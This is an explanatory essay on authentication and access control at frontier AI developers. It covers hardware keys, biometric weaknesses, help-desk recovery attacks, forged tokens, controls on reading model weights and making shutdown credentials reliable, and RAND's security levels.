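YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later, which Yubico released in May 2024, do not have the cloning flaw. Owners can't update the firmware on older keys, so a laboratory that still has any should replace them, at least for staff who can access the weights. NinjaLab says that using an affected key is still safer than using none, because phishing is much easier than cloning a key.

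### Lost keys and spares

The main drawback of a possession factor is that people don't always have the device with them. In one Google experiment, 38 per cent of users did not have access to their phone when challenged. Doerfler and colleagues found that even people who had chosen two-factor authentication passed only 67 per cent of hardware-key challenges, compared with 82 per cent for text messages. Practically everyone who tried to use the key succeeded. Most failures came from people who gave up or switched to another method, probably in many cases because they didn't have the key with them.

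These were ordinary users with no emergency, and over 97 per cent of those who faced a login challenge got into their accounts within a short time. A shutdown officer would presumably take more care of her key, but she might not have even a short time, so her first attempt matters more than it does for someone checking email.

The obvious remedy is a spare key. Nobody can copy a device-bound key, so the officer has to register the second device separately, before she needs it. If each key were unavailable 2 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, she would be without both only once in 2,500 attempts. If she kept both on the same keyring, the spare would hardly help. It would be much better to carry one and keep the other in a safe at work. A third at home would cover a night when she can't get to the office.

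A thief can also use a spare key, and its owner may not notice for months that it is missing. For access to weights, the developer should keep few spares, require a PIN on each and check regularly that they are still there. For shutdown, a false stop can usually be undone, so more spares are worth the risk if the key gives access to nothing else.

Synced passkeys would protect against loss more conveniently, since the officer could use any device connected to her cloud account. But her ability to order a shutdown would then depend on that account, which an attacker might take over or lock. Two or three hardware keys kept in different places give her most of the convenience without that dependence. Unlike text messages and push prompts, they also work when her phone has no signal, although the computer she plugs them into still needs a connection to the system she wants to stop.

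## Fingerprints, faces and voices

A biometric factor is a trait of someone's body or behaviour that a machine can measure, such as a fingerprint, face, voice or way of walking. A shutdown officer cannot forget it like a password or leave it at home like a hardware key. But the machine sometimes accepts the wrong person, and an attacker may be able to copy the trait without its owner noticing.

### Templates and thresholds

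When an engineer enrols her fingerprint on a phone, software turns images of it into a template, a mathematical description of its features. *BrutePrint* (Chen and He, 2023) explains that phones store templates instead of images to limit the damage if someone steals the stored data. At each later login, the sensor takes a new image. The software cleans it up, checks that it seems to come from a live finger and scores its similarity to the template. If the score is above a set threshold, the phone accepts the finger.

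A typed password is either right or wrong, but two readings of the same finger always differ slightly, because the person may press harder or have a cut. The system can therefore accept the wrong person (a false match) or refuse the right one (a false rejection). Requiring a closer match produces fewer false matches but more false rejections. Designers usually aim for few false matches, according to Temoshok and colleagues, because someone wrongly refused can try again or log in another way.

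NIST requires a false match rate no higher than 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group, and recommends a false rejection rate below 5 per cent. The earlier limit on false matches was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. A 5 per cent rejection rate hardly matters to an engineer who wants to read a weight file, but a shutdown officer's first try would fail one time in 20. If the failures were unrelated, two tries would both fail only once in 400, but a scanner may reject a burnt fingertip every time.

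Phones have a stricter limit of 1 false match in 50,000. Chen and He describe a common test that uses 50 images of each of four fingers from 24 people. Testers compare each of the 96 fingers with every image of the other 95, which gives 456,000 comparisons, and the phone passes if it makes no more than nine false matches. The impostors in this test all present their own fingers, so the false match rate does not measure how the phone would respond to a copy of the owner's finger.

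### Checking one person or searching a database

If an engineer shows her badge at a door and then touches a fingerprint reader, the system compares her fingerprint with one template, her own. If the door has only a camera and opens for any enrolled face, the system must compare her face with the template of everyone enrolled, and each comparison is another chance of a false match.

With a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger who claims to be a particular employee succeeds 0.01 per cent of the time. If the system instead searches 1,000 templates, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that he matches somebody is:

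1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a scanner has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger checked against 10,000 stored templates has about a 63 per cent chance of matching at least one. To reduce the chance to 0.01 per cent in a search of 1,000 templates, the company would need a false match rate of about 1 in 10 million. It is much easier to make people show a badge first, so that the scanner checks each person against only one template. A stranger who gets through a search can't choose whom he matches, so he might gain only a receptionist's permissions, but a company guarding weights shouldn't rely on that.

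Repeated tries have a similar effect. After five failures in a row, or ten if the system checks for fakes, NIST requires a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further try. After 50 failures, or 100 with that check, the system must turn the biometric off. A hundred independent tries at 1 in 10,000 would give a stranger about a 1 per cent chance of getting in, compared with 1 in 125,000 for eight guesses at a random six-digit PIN. To reach 1 per cent, the stranger would need a hundred different fingers, because pressing the same one again tends to give the same result. A laboratory should probably set lower limits, which NIST allows.

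### Why nobody can reissue a fingerprint

A password works because other people don't know it. Temoshok and colleagues point out that biometric traits are not secrets, since a photograph captures a face, a high-resolution camera can capture an iris, and people leave fingerprints on whatever they touch.

People also can't replace their fingerprints after a theft. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) held fingerprints from background checks on people who had or wanted security clearances. In September 2015, OPM (2015) announced that thieves had taken the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people, up from its earlier estimate of 1.1 million. *Millions more government fingerprints deemed stolen* (Dilanian, 2015) reported that the thieves had taken images of the fingerprints and that the US government believed the thieves worked for Chinese intelligence.

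OPM could not replace the stolen fingerprints as it could have replaced stolen passwords. It offered protection against identity theft and set up a group to study how an adversary might misuse the prints. Federal experts thought the prints could be misused only in limited ways at the time, but OPM warned that this could change as technology improved. If an AI company hires former officials and uses their fingerprints to control access, a foreign government may already have copies of those prints.

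Some systems can cancel a stolen template and create a different one from the same finger. NIST considers the availability of such systems limited, and they wouldn't stop a thief who has an image of the fingerprint from making a copy of the finger. The owner could enrol another finger, but many border authorities collect prints from all ten.

### Central databases and personal devices

A company can keep everyone's biometric templates in one database, or store each employee's template on her own phone or hardware key and do the check there. NIST recommends checking on the device because a central system is more open to large-scale attacks. When the check happens on the device, the fingerprint does the same job as a hardware key's PIN and never reaches the server.

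A central database of biometric templates would let a shutdown officer use any reader in the company's buildings, whereas a template on her phone is no help if she loses the phone. But the company would have to protect data that it can't replace. NIST requires a central system to authenticate the sensor before the sensor takes a reading, and to send the reading over a protected connection.

Checking fingerprints on the device also has a weakness, because the server has no record of whose fingers are enrolled. Most of the phones that Chen and He examined let the owner enrol five, so a colleague who knows an engineer's passcode may be able to add his own finger and log in as her until somebody checks the phone.

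### Fingerprint casts

Rascagneres and Ventura, in *Phone, computer fingerprint scanners can be defeated with 3-D printing*, tried to fool fingerprint sensors on a deliberately small budget. They published their results in 2020 while working for Cisco Talos, a security research group. They collected fingerprints in three ways:

- They pressed a finger into warm sculptor's clay, as an attacker might do to someone who was drunk or unconscious.
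- They saved the image from a cheap fingerprint reader, such as one that a border officer might use.
- They dusted a print on a glass with graphite powder and photographed it.

The clay served directly as a mould. For the other two methods, they turned the image into a three-dimensional model and printed a mould on a home 3-D printer. They filled the moulds with various materials and found that cheap fabric glue worked best. Getting the size right was the hard part, because the resin shrank as it set and an error of 1 per cent made the fake useless. They made more than 50 moulds over several months.

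They pressed their best fake on each device 20 times and report an average success rate of about 80 per cent. That average apparently excludes devices that no fake ever fooled. The rate on a MacBook Pro was 95 per cent. The fakes never worked on five Windows 10 laptops, two encrypted USB drives or a Samsung A70 phone. The Samsung also rejected real fingers unusually often, which suggests that its extra security and its false rejections are linked.

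The 80 per cent figure is for the best cast after weeks of trial and error, so a thief who made only one cast would probably do much worse. But he could experiment on his own sensor first, as Rascagneres and Ventura did, and bring only the finished cast to the victim's desk. Rascagneres and Ventura conclude that fingerprints protect an ordinary person's lost phone well enough, but that people whom well-funded attackers might target should not use them. An engineer with access to frontier weights is one of those people. If her hardware key has a fingerprint reader, the key may carry a usable print of the finger that unlocks it.

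### Injecting images behind the sensor

Using a cast is a presentation attack, in which the attacker shows a fake to a working sensor. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds false data into the system behind it.

Chen and He tested injection on ten phone models. They took off the back cover and connected a circuit board between the fingerprint sensor and the processor, using equipment that cost about $15 in total. On eight of the phones, the sensor sent its images unencrypted, so the board could replace them with images from a database of other people's fingerprints. An attacker who could try enough of these images would eventually get a false match.

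The limit on failed tries should have prevented this, but a flaw let the board bypass it. Phones take several images during each try, and most of the phones tested cancel a try if the hardware seems to malfunction. On a phone that takes four images, the board can send three fingerprints and then corrupt the fourth image. If any of the three matches, the phone unlocks. Otherwise it detects an error, cancels the try and doesn't count it as a failure. Two Huawei phones had a different flaw and kept comparing fingerprints after reaching the limit. The board could recognise a match because the phone took fewer images when one occurred.

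The phones also check for fakes, and one OnePlus model rejected all 1,000 images that Chen and He had taken with a different type of sensor. They trained a neural network to make such images look like those from the phone's own sensor, and the phone then stopped rejecting them as fakes. They then injected 200 converted images of fingerprints that matched the enrolled finger, and 71 per cent unlocked the phone. This figure measures how often matching fingerprints still match after conversion. A randomly chosen stranger's fingerprint would succeed far less often.

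Chen and He estimated how long a full attack would take but did not time real break-ins on each phone. At one image a second and a false match rate of 1 in 50,000, an attack takes 50,000 seconds on average, or 13.9 hours. With five enrolled fingers, the average drops to 2.8 hours because each image has five chances to match. The estimate for the fastest phone was 40 minutes. These estimates seem to assume that the phones only just meet the 1 in 50,000 limit, so a more accurate phone would probably take longer to break into.

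The attack failed on both iPhones in the study. The researchers could get 15 tries instead of five, but Apple encrypts the link between the sensor and the processor, so they couldn't inject images. The Android phones ran versions 8 to 11, and manufacturers may have fixed the flaws since. An attacker also needs the phone for hours with its cover off. An engineer who reports her phone missing therefore has a reasonable chance of having her access revoked in time, although she may not notice until morning if it is taken while she sleeps.

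### Liveness detection, faces and voices

The usual defence against presentation attacks is liveness detection, which looks for signs that a reading comes from a living person. For fingerprints, these signs include the texture of the skin and the contrast between ridges and valleys. NIST requires liveness detection for faces and recommends it for fingerprints and irises. It also recommends that systems accept fewer than 7 per cent of fakes in tests.

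This target is fairly lenient when an attacker can try ten times before the system slows him down. If each try had an independent 7 per cent chance of success, he would have a 52 per cent chance of getting in. In practice the tries are not independent, because success depends mostly on how much skill and money went into the fake. A poor mask may fail all ten times, but an AI laboratory has to expect good ones, which may succeed on the first try.

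Liveness detection is also little use against a forged image that shows signs of life. NHIMG's *NIST 800-63-4 raises the bar on digital identity assurance* notes that a system can be good at spotting masks and photographs and still accept synthetic video from an attacker who has tampered with the camera or its data stream. NIST recommends that services check that the data came from a genuine sensor, for example by having the sensor authenticate itself. This should be easier with a fixed camera on the company's premises than with the webcam on an employee's laptop.

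A camera can read a person's face while they are doing something else, so NIST also requires a deliberate action, such as pressing a button. Without that step, a shutdown officer might approve an order just by looking at her phone. Even with it, someone could force her to look at the camera and press the button.

NIST bans voice comparison, probably because software can now imitate a voice from a recording. Senior people at AI companies give many interviews, so recordings of their voices are easy to find. A duty engineer who gets a phone call ordering them to shut down a model, or to copy its weights, should not treat a familiar voice as proof of who is calling.

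### What a fingerprint adds to a login

NIST accepts a biometric only alongside a physical authenticator, so a foreign intelligence service with the fingerprints stolen from OPM would still need to steal an engineer's key. The rule also means that people who use biometrics still have to carry a device.

Services must also offer an alternative to the biometric. If a hardware key accepts either a fingerprint or a PIN, a thief can attack whichever is easier, so adding a fingerprint reader doesn't make the key harder to unlock. The reader saves time and spares the engineer from typing her PIN where a camera might record it. These benefits are modest for access to weights, and a laboratory could reasonably issue keys that accept only a PIN.

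An alternative to the fingerprint is essential for shutdown. Chen and He note that phones stop accepting fingerprints after a restart or too many failed attempts, and that most Android phones also do so after 72 hours without use. If the officer keeps an emergency phone in a safe for a month, she will need a passcode that she may have forgotten, so she should practise with the passcode as well as her finger. She also can't give a deputy her fingerprint over the telephone, as she could a password, so each deputy needs to enrol in advance on a separate device.

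### Biometric checks at the door

Biometrics are more useful at the entrance to a building. The company owns the reader, a guard can watch for masks and false fingertips, and fingerprints are much harder for employees to share than a badge and PIN.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays a Financial Times report from July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scans for access to sensitive laboratories. The newspaper cited unnamed people close to the company. OpenAI said it was investing heavily in security but was not responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. SiliconANGLE adds that OpenAI had cut some of its systems off from outside networks. To reach isolated systems, a thief may have to enter the building or recruit someone who works there, which gives a company more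 reason to invest in controlling who enters.

Replacing badge readers with fingerprint readers wouldn't stop an intruder who follows an employee through the door. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* reports that on 15 April 2026, a man got into Anthropic's lobby by following closely behind an employee who had swiped a badge. A guard rushed to stop him, and the man said he had come to warn an executive who was "going to be killed".

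The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims at the highest level on RAND's scale. It calls for a small vestibule with interlocking doors at every entrance to and exit from the areas where staff can reach the most sensitive models. Anyone entering must pass multi-factor authentication, and sensors check that nobody has followed them in. Either a guard or an automatic controller may operate the doors.

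Authentication at the vestibule could use a badge and a PIN, without biometrics. But Thiergart and colleagues also want the vestibule to stop employees from sharing credentials, and checking a fingerprint or face would help with that. Alcatraz, which sells face recognition systems, claims in a press release, *New Survey Reveals Nearly One in Three Employees Are Ready To Ditch* (2026), that the world's largest AI data centres already use its systems at their entrances.

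In Alcatraz's survey, 52 per cent of people worried about being locked out if biometric technology failed, which was the most common concern. The doors to a room that holds model weights should stay shut when the reader fails. An officer who needs to reach a shutdown control in that room would want a guard who could let her in, but that guard could also let in a thief. The company can avoid this conflict by putting the shutdown controls in a different room from the weights.

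## What combining factors adds, and how attackers go around it

Passwords, devices and bodily traits have different weaknesses, so an attacker who can defeat one may get nowhere with another.

| | Something known (password, PIN) | Something held (phone, hardware key) | Bodily trait (fingerprint, face) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Easy for common passwords, infeasible for long random ones | Infeasible for a key's signature; short codes need a limit on tries | A stranger may match by chance, up to 1 time in 10,000 under NIST's limit |
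| Phishing | A fake site can collect a password | A fake site can relay a code, but not a hardware key's signature | A fake site gets nothing if the check happens on the device |
| Copying | Easy, and the owner may not notice | Very hard for a hardware key, easier for a synced passkey | Possible from a photograph or a print on a glass |
| Theft | A thief can take a written copy | A thief can take the device, but the owner usually notices | A thief can take stored images or templates |
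| Loss | People forget | People mislay or break devices | Rare, though an injury can stop the reader working |
| Replacement | Minutes, from anywhere | A new device has to reach its owner | Impossible, except by switching to another finger |
| Remote use | Works from any computer, and the owner can tell a deputy | The owner needs the device with her | The owner needs a reader that knows her |

A PIN and a hardware key protect an account better than a password and a six-digit code, because a single fake login page can collect both the password and the code.

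### Multiplying the risks

Suppose that attackers who target an engineer's account defeat her password in 2 per cent of campaigns and her hardware key in 2 per cent. If the login requires both, an attacker has to defeat both in the same campaign. The usual argument for multi-factor authentication multiplies the two chances:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

These figures are only illustrative, but on this reasoning the second factor cuts the risk fiftyfold, to one campaign in 2,500.

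The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, meaning that an attacker who has the password is no more likely than any other to get past the key. The general rule is:

P(both fail) = P(password fails) × P(key fails, given that the password has failed)

If a tenth of the attackers who got the password also got past the key, both would fail in 0.2 per cent of campaigns, five times the first estimate. Meyer and colleagues found a conditional rate of this kind, a failure rate of 1.44 per cent among Microsoft accounts with leaked passwords. This rate is more useful than an overall average because it already includes any link between the two failures.

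Differences in attackers' skill are enough to break the assumption that the factors fail independently. Suppose nine campaigns in ten come from amateurs who never defeat either factor, and the tenth comes from a skilled group that defeats each factor 20 per cent of the time. Each factor then fails in 2 per cent of all campaigns, so under independence both would fail in 0.04 per cent. But even if the skilled group's successes against the password and the key are unrelated, both fail in 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4 per cent of campaigns, ten times that estimate. A laboratory that expects to face the skilled group should plan for the group's 4 per cent success rate against both factors.

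### Factors that fail together

Many logins that nominally combine two factors are vulnerable to what safety engineers call a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats several safeguards at once.

An engineer might keep her passwords in an app on the same phone that generates her one-time codes. These are two factors, something she knows and something she has, but malware that controls the phone, or a thief who snatches it while it is unlocked, may be able to read both. If this happened in 0.5 per cent of campaigns, the total risk would be at least 0.5 per cent, and the 0.04 per cent from separate failures would add little. The code would still stop a criminal who had bought her password from a bulk leak and had no access to her phone. Moving the second factor to a hardware key removes this common cause of failure, but she then has to carry the key.

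A PIN and a hardware key can fail together in a robbery. The key's limit on PIN guesses doesn't help if the robber has watched the engineer type her PIN in a café, finds it on a slip of paper in the bag with the key, or demands it from her. The PIN therefore protects very well against an opportunist but much less against someone who has planned the theft. Reporting the loss quickly, or requiring a colleague somewhere else to approve access to the weights, helps more against a planned theft.

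If a hardware key accepts either a fingerprint or a PIN, the fingerprint reader does not add a third factor, and it can make the key easier to unlock. Suppose a thief who has the key could defeat the PIN 1 per cent of the time and the fingerprint reader 5 per cent of the time, independently. If the key required both, the thief would succeed 0.05 per cent of the time. If it accepted either, the thief would succeed about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the PIN alone.

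A theft from the supplier can also compromise many users' devices at once. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, intruders in 2011 stole secret keys behind SecurID, RSA's code-generating device, which tens of millions of people used. Users could not have prevented this theft by guarding their devices.

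### Adding a recovery route

Now suppose that the engineer's company has a help desk that can replace both her password and her key, and that attackers manage to deceive it in 1 per cent of campaigns. If this is unrelated to the other failures, the total risk is:

1 − (1 − 0.0004) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.04%

The help desk now accounts for nearly all the risk. If the company made the password and the key each ten times harder to defeat, the total would fall only to 1.00 per cent. If it halved the number of successful deceptions, the total would fall to 0.54 per cent. Requiring a second factor multiplies two small chances together, but every other way into the account adds its own risk to the total.

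RAND notes that companies often neglect these alternative routes. Its examples include the procedure for a lost security key, urgent access without the usual approvals, and an administrator's ability to enter someone else's account. An attacker may need patience to find a weak route, but RAND thinks exploiting it should then be fairly easy. Attackers can also avoid the stronger factors by downgrading a login to text messages or stealing an open session. Those attacks usually start with the engineer or her computer, whereas someone who deceives the help desk may never contact her.

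### Help-desk resets

Account recovery, which restores access for someone who can no longer log in, often depends on one person's judgement. At a large company, that person may be a contractor's employee answering phone calls with a queue waiting.

*Scattered Spider* (FBI and CISA, 2023), an advisory from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation and the national cybersecurity agency, describes a criminal group of that name that targets large companies and their contracted help desks. Press reports had linked the group to intrusions two months earlier at the casino companies MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. According to an update to the advisory (FBI and CISA, 2025), the attackers pose as employees and persuade help-desk staff to give out sensitive information, reset a password and move the employee's multi-factor authentication to a device that the attackers control. The attackers then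 have a valid second factor of their own, however strong the employee's was.

British retailers suffered similar attacks in April 2025. Marks & Spencer (M&S) was already using two-factor logins. Its chairman, Archie Norman, said in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that attackers got in on 17 April by impersonating a particular person whose details they had, and that their way in partly involved another company. M&S discovered the intruders two days later, and Norman put the lost profit at about £300 million before insurance and other recoveries.

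Norman did not mention a help desk. Reuters' *M&S, Co-op cyberattackers duped IT help desks into resetting passwords, says report* (2025) repeats a claim by the technology site BleepingComputer that the attackers persuaded help desks at M&S and another retailer, Co-op, to reset employees' passwords. An adviser at the security company Huntress told Computer Weekly that the M&S attackers telephoned an outside service desk. Both accounts fit what Norman said, though neither comes from M&S. The evidence on Co-op is firmer because the company itself told MPs that the attackers had impersonated an employee and answered security questions to get an account reset (Claims Journal, 2025).

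Norman pointed out that 50,000 people worked on M&S's systems and that an attacker needed to succeed with only one of them. A frontier AI developer has far fewer people with access to its weights, so it can use a recovery process that would be far too slow for a retailer.

NIST recognises four general methods of account recovery: a code the user saved in advance, a code sent to a registered address, a code sent to a trusted contact, and a repeat of the original identity check. A service may also use another method, such as a conversation with an agent, if it analyses the risk first. The strictest rule applies to accounts that can log in at AAL3, NIST's highest authentication level, and whose owners had the most thorough identity check when they joined. These owners must match a biometric that the service collected from them in person.

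If the original identity check was less thorough, however, NIST lets an AAL3 account follow the recovery rules for AAL2. A laboratory could therefore give its engineers strong hardware keys and still replace them under a weaker procedure. For access to weights, it would be better to have everyone recover their accounts in person, with a guard or manager comparing the engineer with her enrolment record. Biometrics seem more useful here than in a daily login, because the person being checked has lost her other means of logging in. But the laboratory then has to keep biometric data it can't replace after a theft, and an engineer who loses her key at a conference can't reach the weights until she gets back to an office. This delay seems acceptable for someone who only wants to read a weight file.

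The same delay could make a shutdown credential useless. NIST warns that recovery may involve long waits, so a shutdown officer shouldn't have to rely on it in an emergency. Enrolling spare keys in advance is much better. NIST requires services to let users register more than one authenticator and to make them log in at the required level before adding another. If the account already supports AAL3, for instance, the officer must log in at AAL3 to add an AAL3 key. The service must also notify her of the new key through a separate channel.

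Spares have a drawback too. An older NIST text, *Authenticator Lifecycle Management*, notes that more secure recovery leaves people with more authenticators to manage. If a service has no other recovery route, a user who loses all of them permanently loses the account. IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, gives the example of Reddit, where this happens to a user who has lost her password, devices and backup codes. This is easier for a company to fix, because it knows its employees and can open a new account for one who turns up in person.

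Notifications are easy to send, but they only help if somebody reacts in time. NIST requires a service to notify the user after every account recovery, so that she can object if she didn't ask for it. At Co-op, according to Claims Journal, the malicious activity came about an hour after the attackers got in. An employee who was asleep or on a flight would have seen a notification too late. To allow for such delays, a laboratory could bar any newly recovered account from accessing the weights for a day or two.

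Attackers can also misuse the process for reporting a lost device. NIST wants services to disable lost authenticators promptly and recommends making a loss easy to report, with only one factor required. It reasons that failing to disable a stolen device usually does more harm than disabling one by mistake. That is sensible for weights, but someone who has stolen a shutdown officer's password might be able to report her hardware key as lost, and she would find out when she tried to use it. Before disabling a shutdown key, the company should call the officer on a known number and check that another officer can act in the meantime. If the key really was stolen, these checks give the thief a little longer to use it.

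### Break-glass access

Break-glass access is emergency access that skips the normal controls. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of protection, certain people may have it for administrative, legal or emergency reasons. They might work in technical operations, the legal department or law enforcement, and they might have access to every relevant encryption key. RAND says break-glass access is particularly concerning because it bypasses many defences at once and can reach material that is otherwise hard to reach. Some of these departments also have little technical expertise, which may make their staff easier to deceive.

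A developer probably needs some emergency ("break-glass") access to its weights, but no single employee should be able to use it from a laptop. Being locked out is usually only an inconvenience, but if the weights are encrypted and everyone with a key loses it, the developer loses a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The developer could keep the emergency credential on a hardware key in a guarded safe, set off an alarm whenever anyone uses it, and replace it after each use. These measures make the credential slower to use, and somebody has to be on duty to answer the alarm.

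Slowness matters more for shutdown, because the credential exists for emergencies. A developer can reasonably make its emergency ("break-glass") route to shutdown much easier to use, provided that it gives access to nothing else. An emergency administrator account that can both stop a model and copy its weights is a bad compromise, because making it easy enough for a tired officer to use at night also gives a thief an easy route to the weights. Two separate accounts avoid this problem, but the developer has to test both. Otherwise it may discover during an emergency that the shutdown account has expired.

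### Forged login tokens

After a user logs in, an identity service usually issues a signed token. Other systems then check only that the token's signature is genuine, instead of checking the user's password and hardware key again. Anyone who has the signing key, the private key that makes these signatures, can therefore create a valid token for any user, whereas a stolen session gives access to only one account.

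In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did this with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes the group as affiliated with China and engaged in espionage. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for business and government email as well. The group read mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department discovered the intrusion using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence.

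Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider and a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when it fails. It later admitted that it had found no crash dump containing the key. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

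Almost as soon as Microsoft disabled the key, Storm-0558 tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. A phishing-resistant login would have helped at that point, but it would not have stopped the attackers earlier, while they could forge tokens. RAND notes that the attackers in the SolarWinds breach, an espionage campaign discovered in 2020 that spread through a software company's updates, had forged Microsoft cloud tokens before Storm-0558 did.

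The most direct remedy is to keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that makes signatures without releasing the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends this where feasible, but says traditional modules may not be able to handle the largest services. An AI developer has far fewer logins than Microsoft, so scale should be less of an obstacle. An intruder who controls the software that sends requests to the module may still be able to get tokens signed, but would have to stay inside the network to do it, which would give the developer more chances to notice the intrusion.

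The Board also recommends that services replace signing keys often, for example every month, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had been replacing its consumer keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Stopping avoided further outages of that kind, but the 2016 key, which Microsoft had planned to retire that March, stayed valid. The Board found that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. Automating the process makes mistakes less likely, though the company has to build and monitor the system.

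Another defence is to record every token in a database when the service issues it, and to reject any token that isn't there. A forged token fails this check even if its signature is valid. Google redesigned its identity system to work this way as much as possible after attackers broke into its network in 2009. The Board notes that the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. Also, nobody can use a token while the database is unavailable.

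Requiring a fresh touch of the hardware key to read the weights would defeat both forged tokens and stolen sessions, if the storage system itself checks the key's signature before releasing a file. This takes more engineering and interrupts people more often, but few people should need to read the whole file.

If a shutdown order depends on the company's main identity service, an attacker who takes that service down can block the shutdown without defeating any of the officer's factors. The developer could give the shutdown system its own small identity service and signing key, which would keep working if the main service failed. The developer would then have to guard a second signing key, on a system that staff seldom use and could easily neglect.

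## How developers control access to model weights

Most people at an AI company never need a copy of a model's weights. RAND points out that staff and software use the weights constantly but rarely need free access to the whole file, so a developer can offer them an interface that resists copying. For the small group that does need the file, developers add further controls after the login, because a login can confirm a person's identity but not whether she has a good reason to read the weights that day.

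### A request to read the weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company's engineers request access to model weights. Anthropic published it with Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. An engineer who needs the weights authenticates with a hardware key and gives a justification. A second person must authorise the request at the time it is made. The engineer's access ends automatically after a limited period.

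The hardware key stops someone who has bought or phished the engineer's password. The justification stops very little by itself, since a thief can invent a reason, but the approver can question it and investigators can compare it with what she did. The second approval is the only step that limits the engineer herself. An attacker who has taken over her account also has to deceive or compromise somebody else to get it. Automatic expiry protects against later thefts. If she needed the file once in March and kept her access, malware that reached her laptop in September would have access too. Anthropic had planned the same sequence in October 2024, aiming to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the weights.

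A second approver who has seen several hundred honest requests has little reason to examine the next one closely, and may tap "Yes" as the Uber contractor did. A close colleague can tell whether the justification makes sense but may not want to question a friend, while someone from another team is more independent but knows less about the work. For something as valuable as frontier weights, it is probably worth having the approver call the engineer before agreeing.

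None of these steps stops malware that waits until an engineer requests access for a legitimate reason and a colleague approves, then copies the weights while her access lasts. Anthropic's main defence against this is to let only approved software run on employees' devices, which it says blocks less sophisticated malware.

### What changed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, but kept the two-party rule. In a risk report that month, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weights, including hardware keys and a second employee's approval, which it also applies to other sensitive resources.

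Several other controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen login. Users of privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour. At one gigabit a second, a thief could copy at most about 450 gigabytes before a stolen session expired, a twelfth of what NIST's limit would allow. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems that contain weights. Those systems also reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. A thief therefore can't use a stolen session token from his own computer and has to work from inside Anthropic's network, where he is easier to notice. Another control blocks writing the weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter.

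The new policy changed how firmly Anthropic commits to such measures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that under the old policy the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic now says it found the old lists of specific controls "overly rigid". It instead publishes a roadmap of security goals, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

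A fixed list can go out of date, and a company that found a better method than two-party approval shouldn't have to keep the old one to comply with its own policy. But outsiders can check a specific promise more easily than a general aim, and promising to require a second person's approval would require little change from Anthropic, since it already does so. The February list is best read as a description of Anthropic's practices at the time. It may already be out of date, because the company published a second risk report in August (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

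### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5, gives a way to judge these controls against particular attackers. Each level includes many measures besides those for controlling access:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds to access control |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Hardware keys for sensitive interactions |
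| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and company insiders | Approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | Isolation of the systems that hold the weights |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | Stricter isolation |

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, despite their similar names. Reducing insider risk is a main purpose of SL3. Anthropic's controls include hardware keys and two-party approval, but ASL-3 does not aim to stop insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights.

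Developers do not publish where they stand on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might be doing some of the work for SL4, while some were much further behind. She added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. Thiergart co-leads a task force on SL5 and talks to the companies' security staff, so her estimate has some basis, but it is informal and more than a year old. OpenAI's reported isolation of some systems fits the upper part of the scale, but would not by itself put the company at SL4.

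Isolation seems to be the hardest step for a company that sells access to its models, because customers need to reach them over the internet. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to put isolated environments into real use for some models "in the near future". It had done little work on the physical security they would need.

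### The draft SL5 standard

The draft Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is meant to give developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. The contributors include the heads of security at OpenAI and Fluidstack, a deputy head at Anthropic and a former head at Google DeepMind. According to the draft, being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement of all of it.

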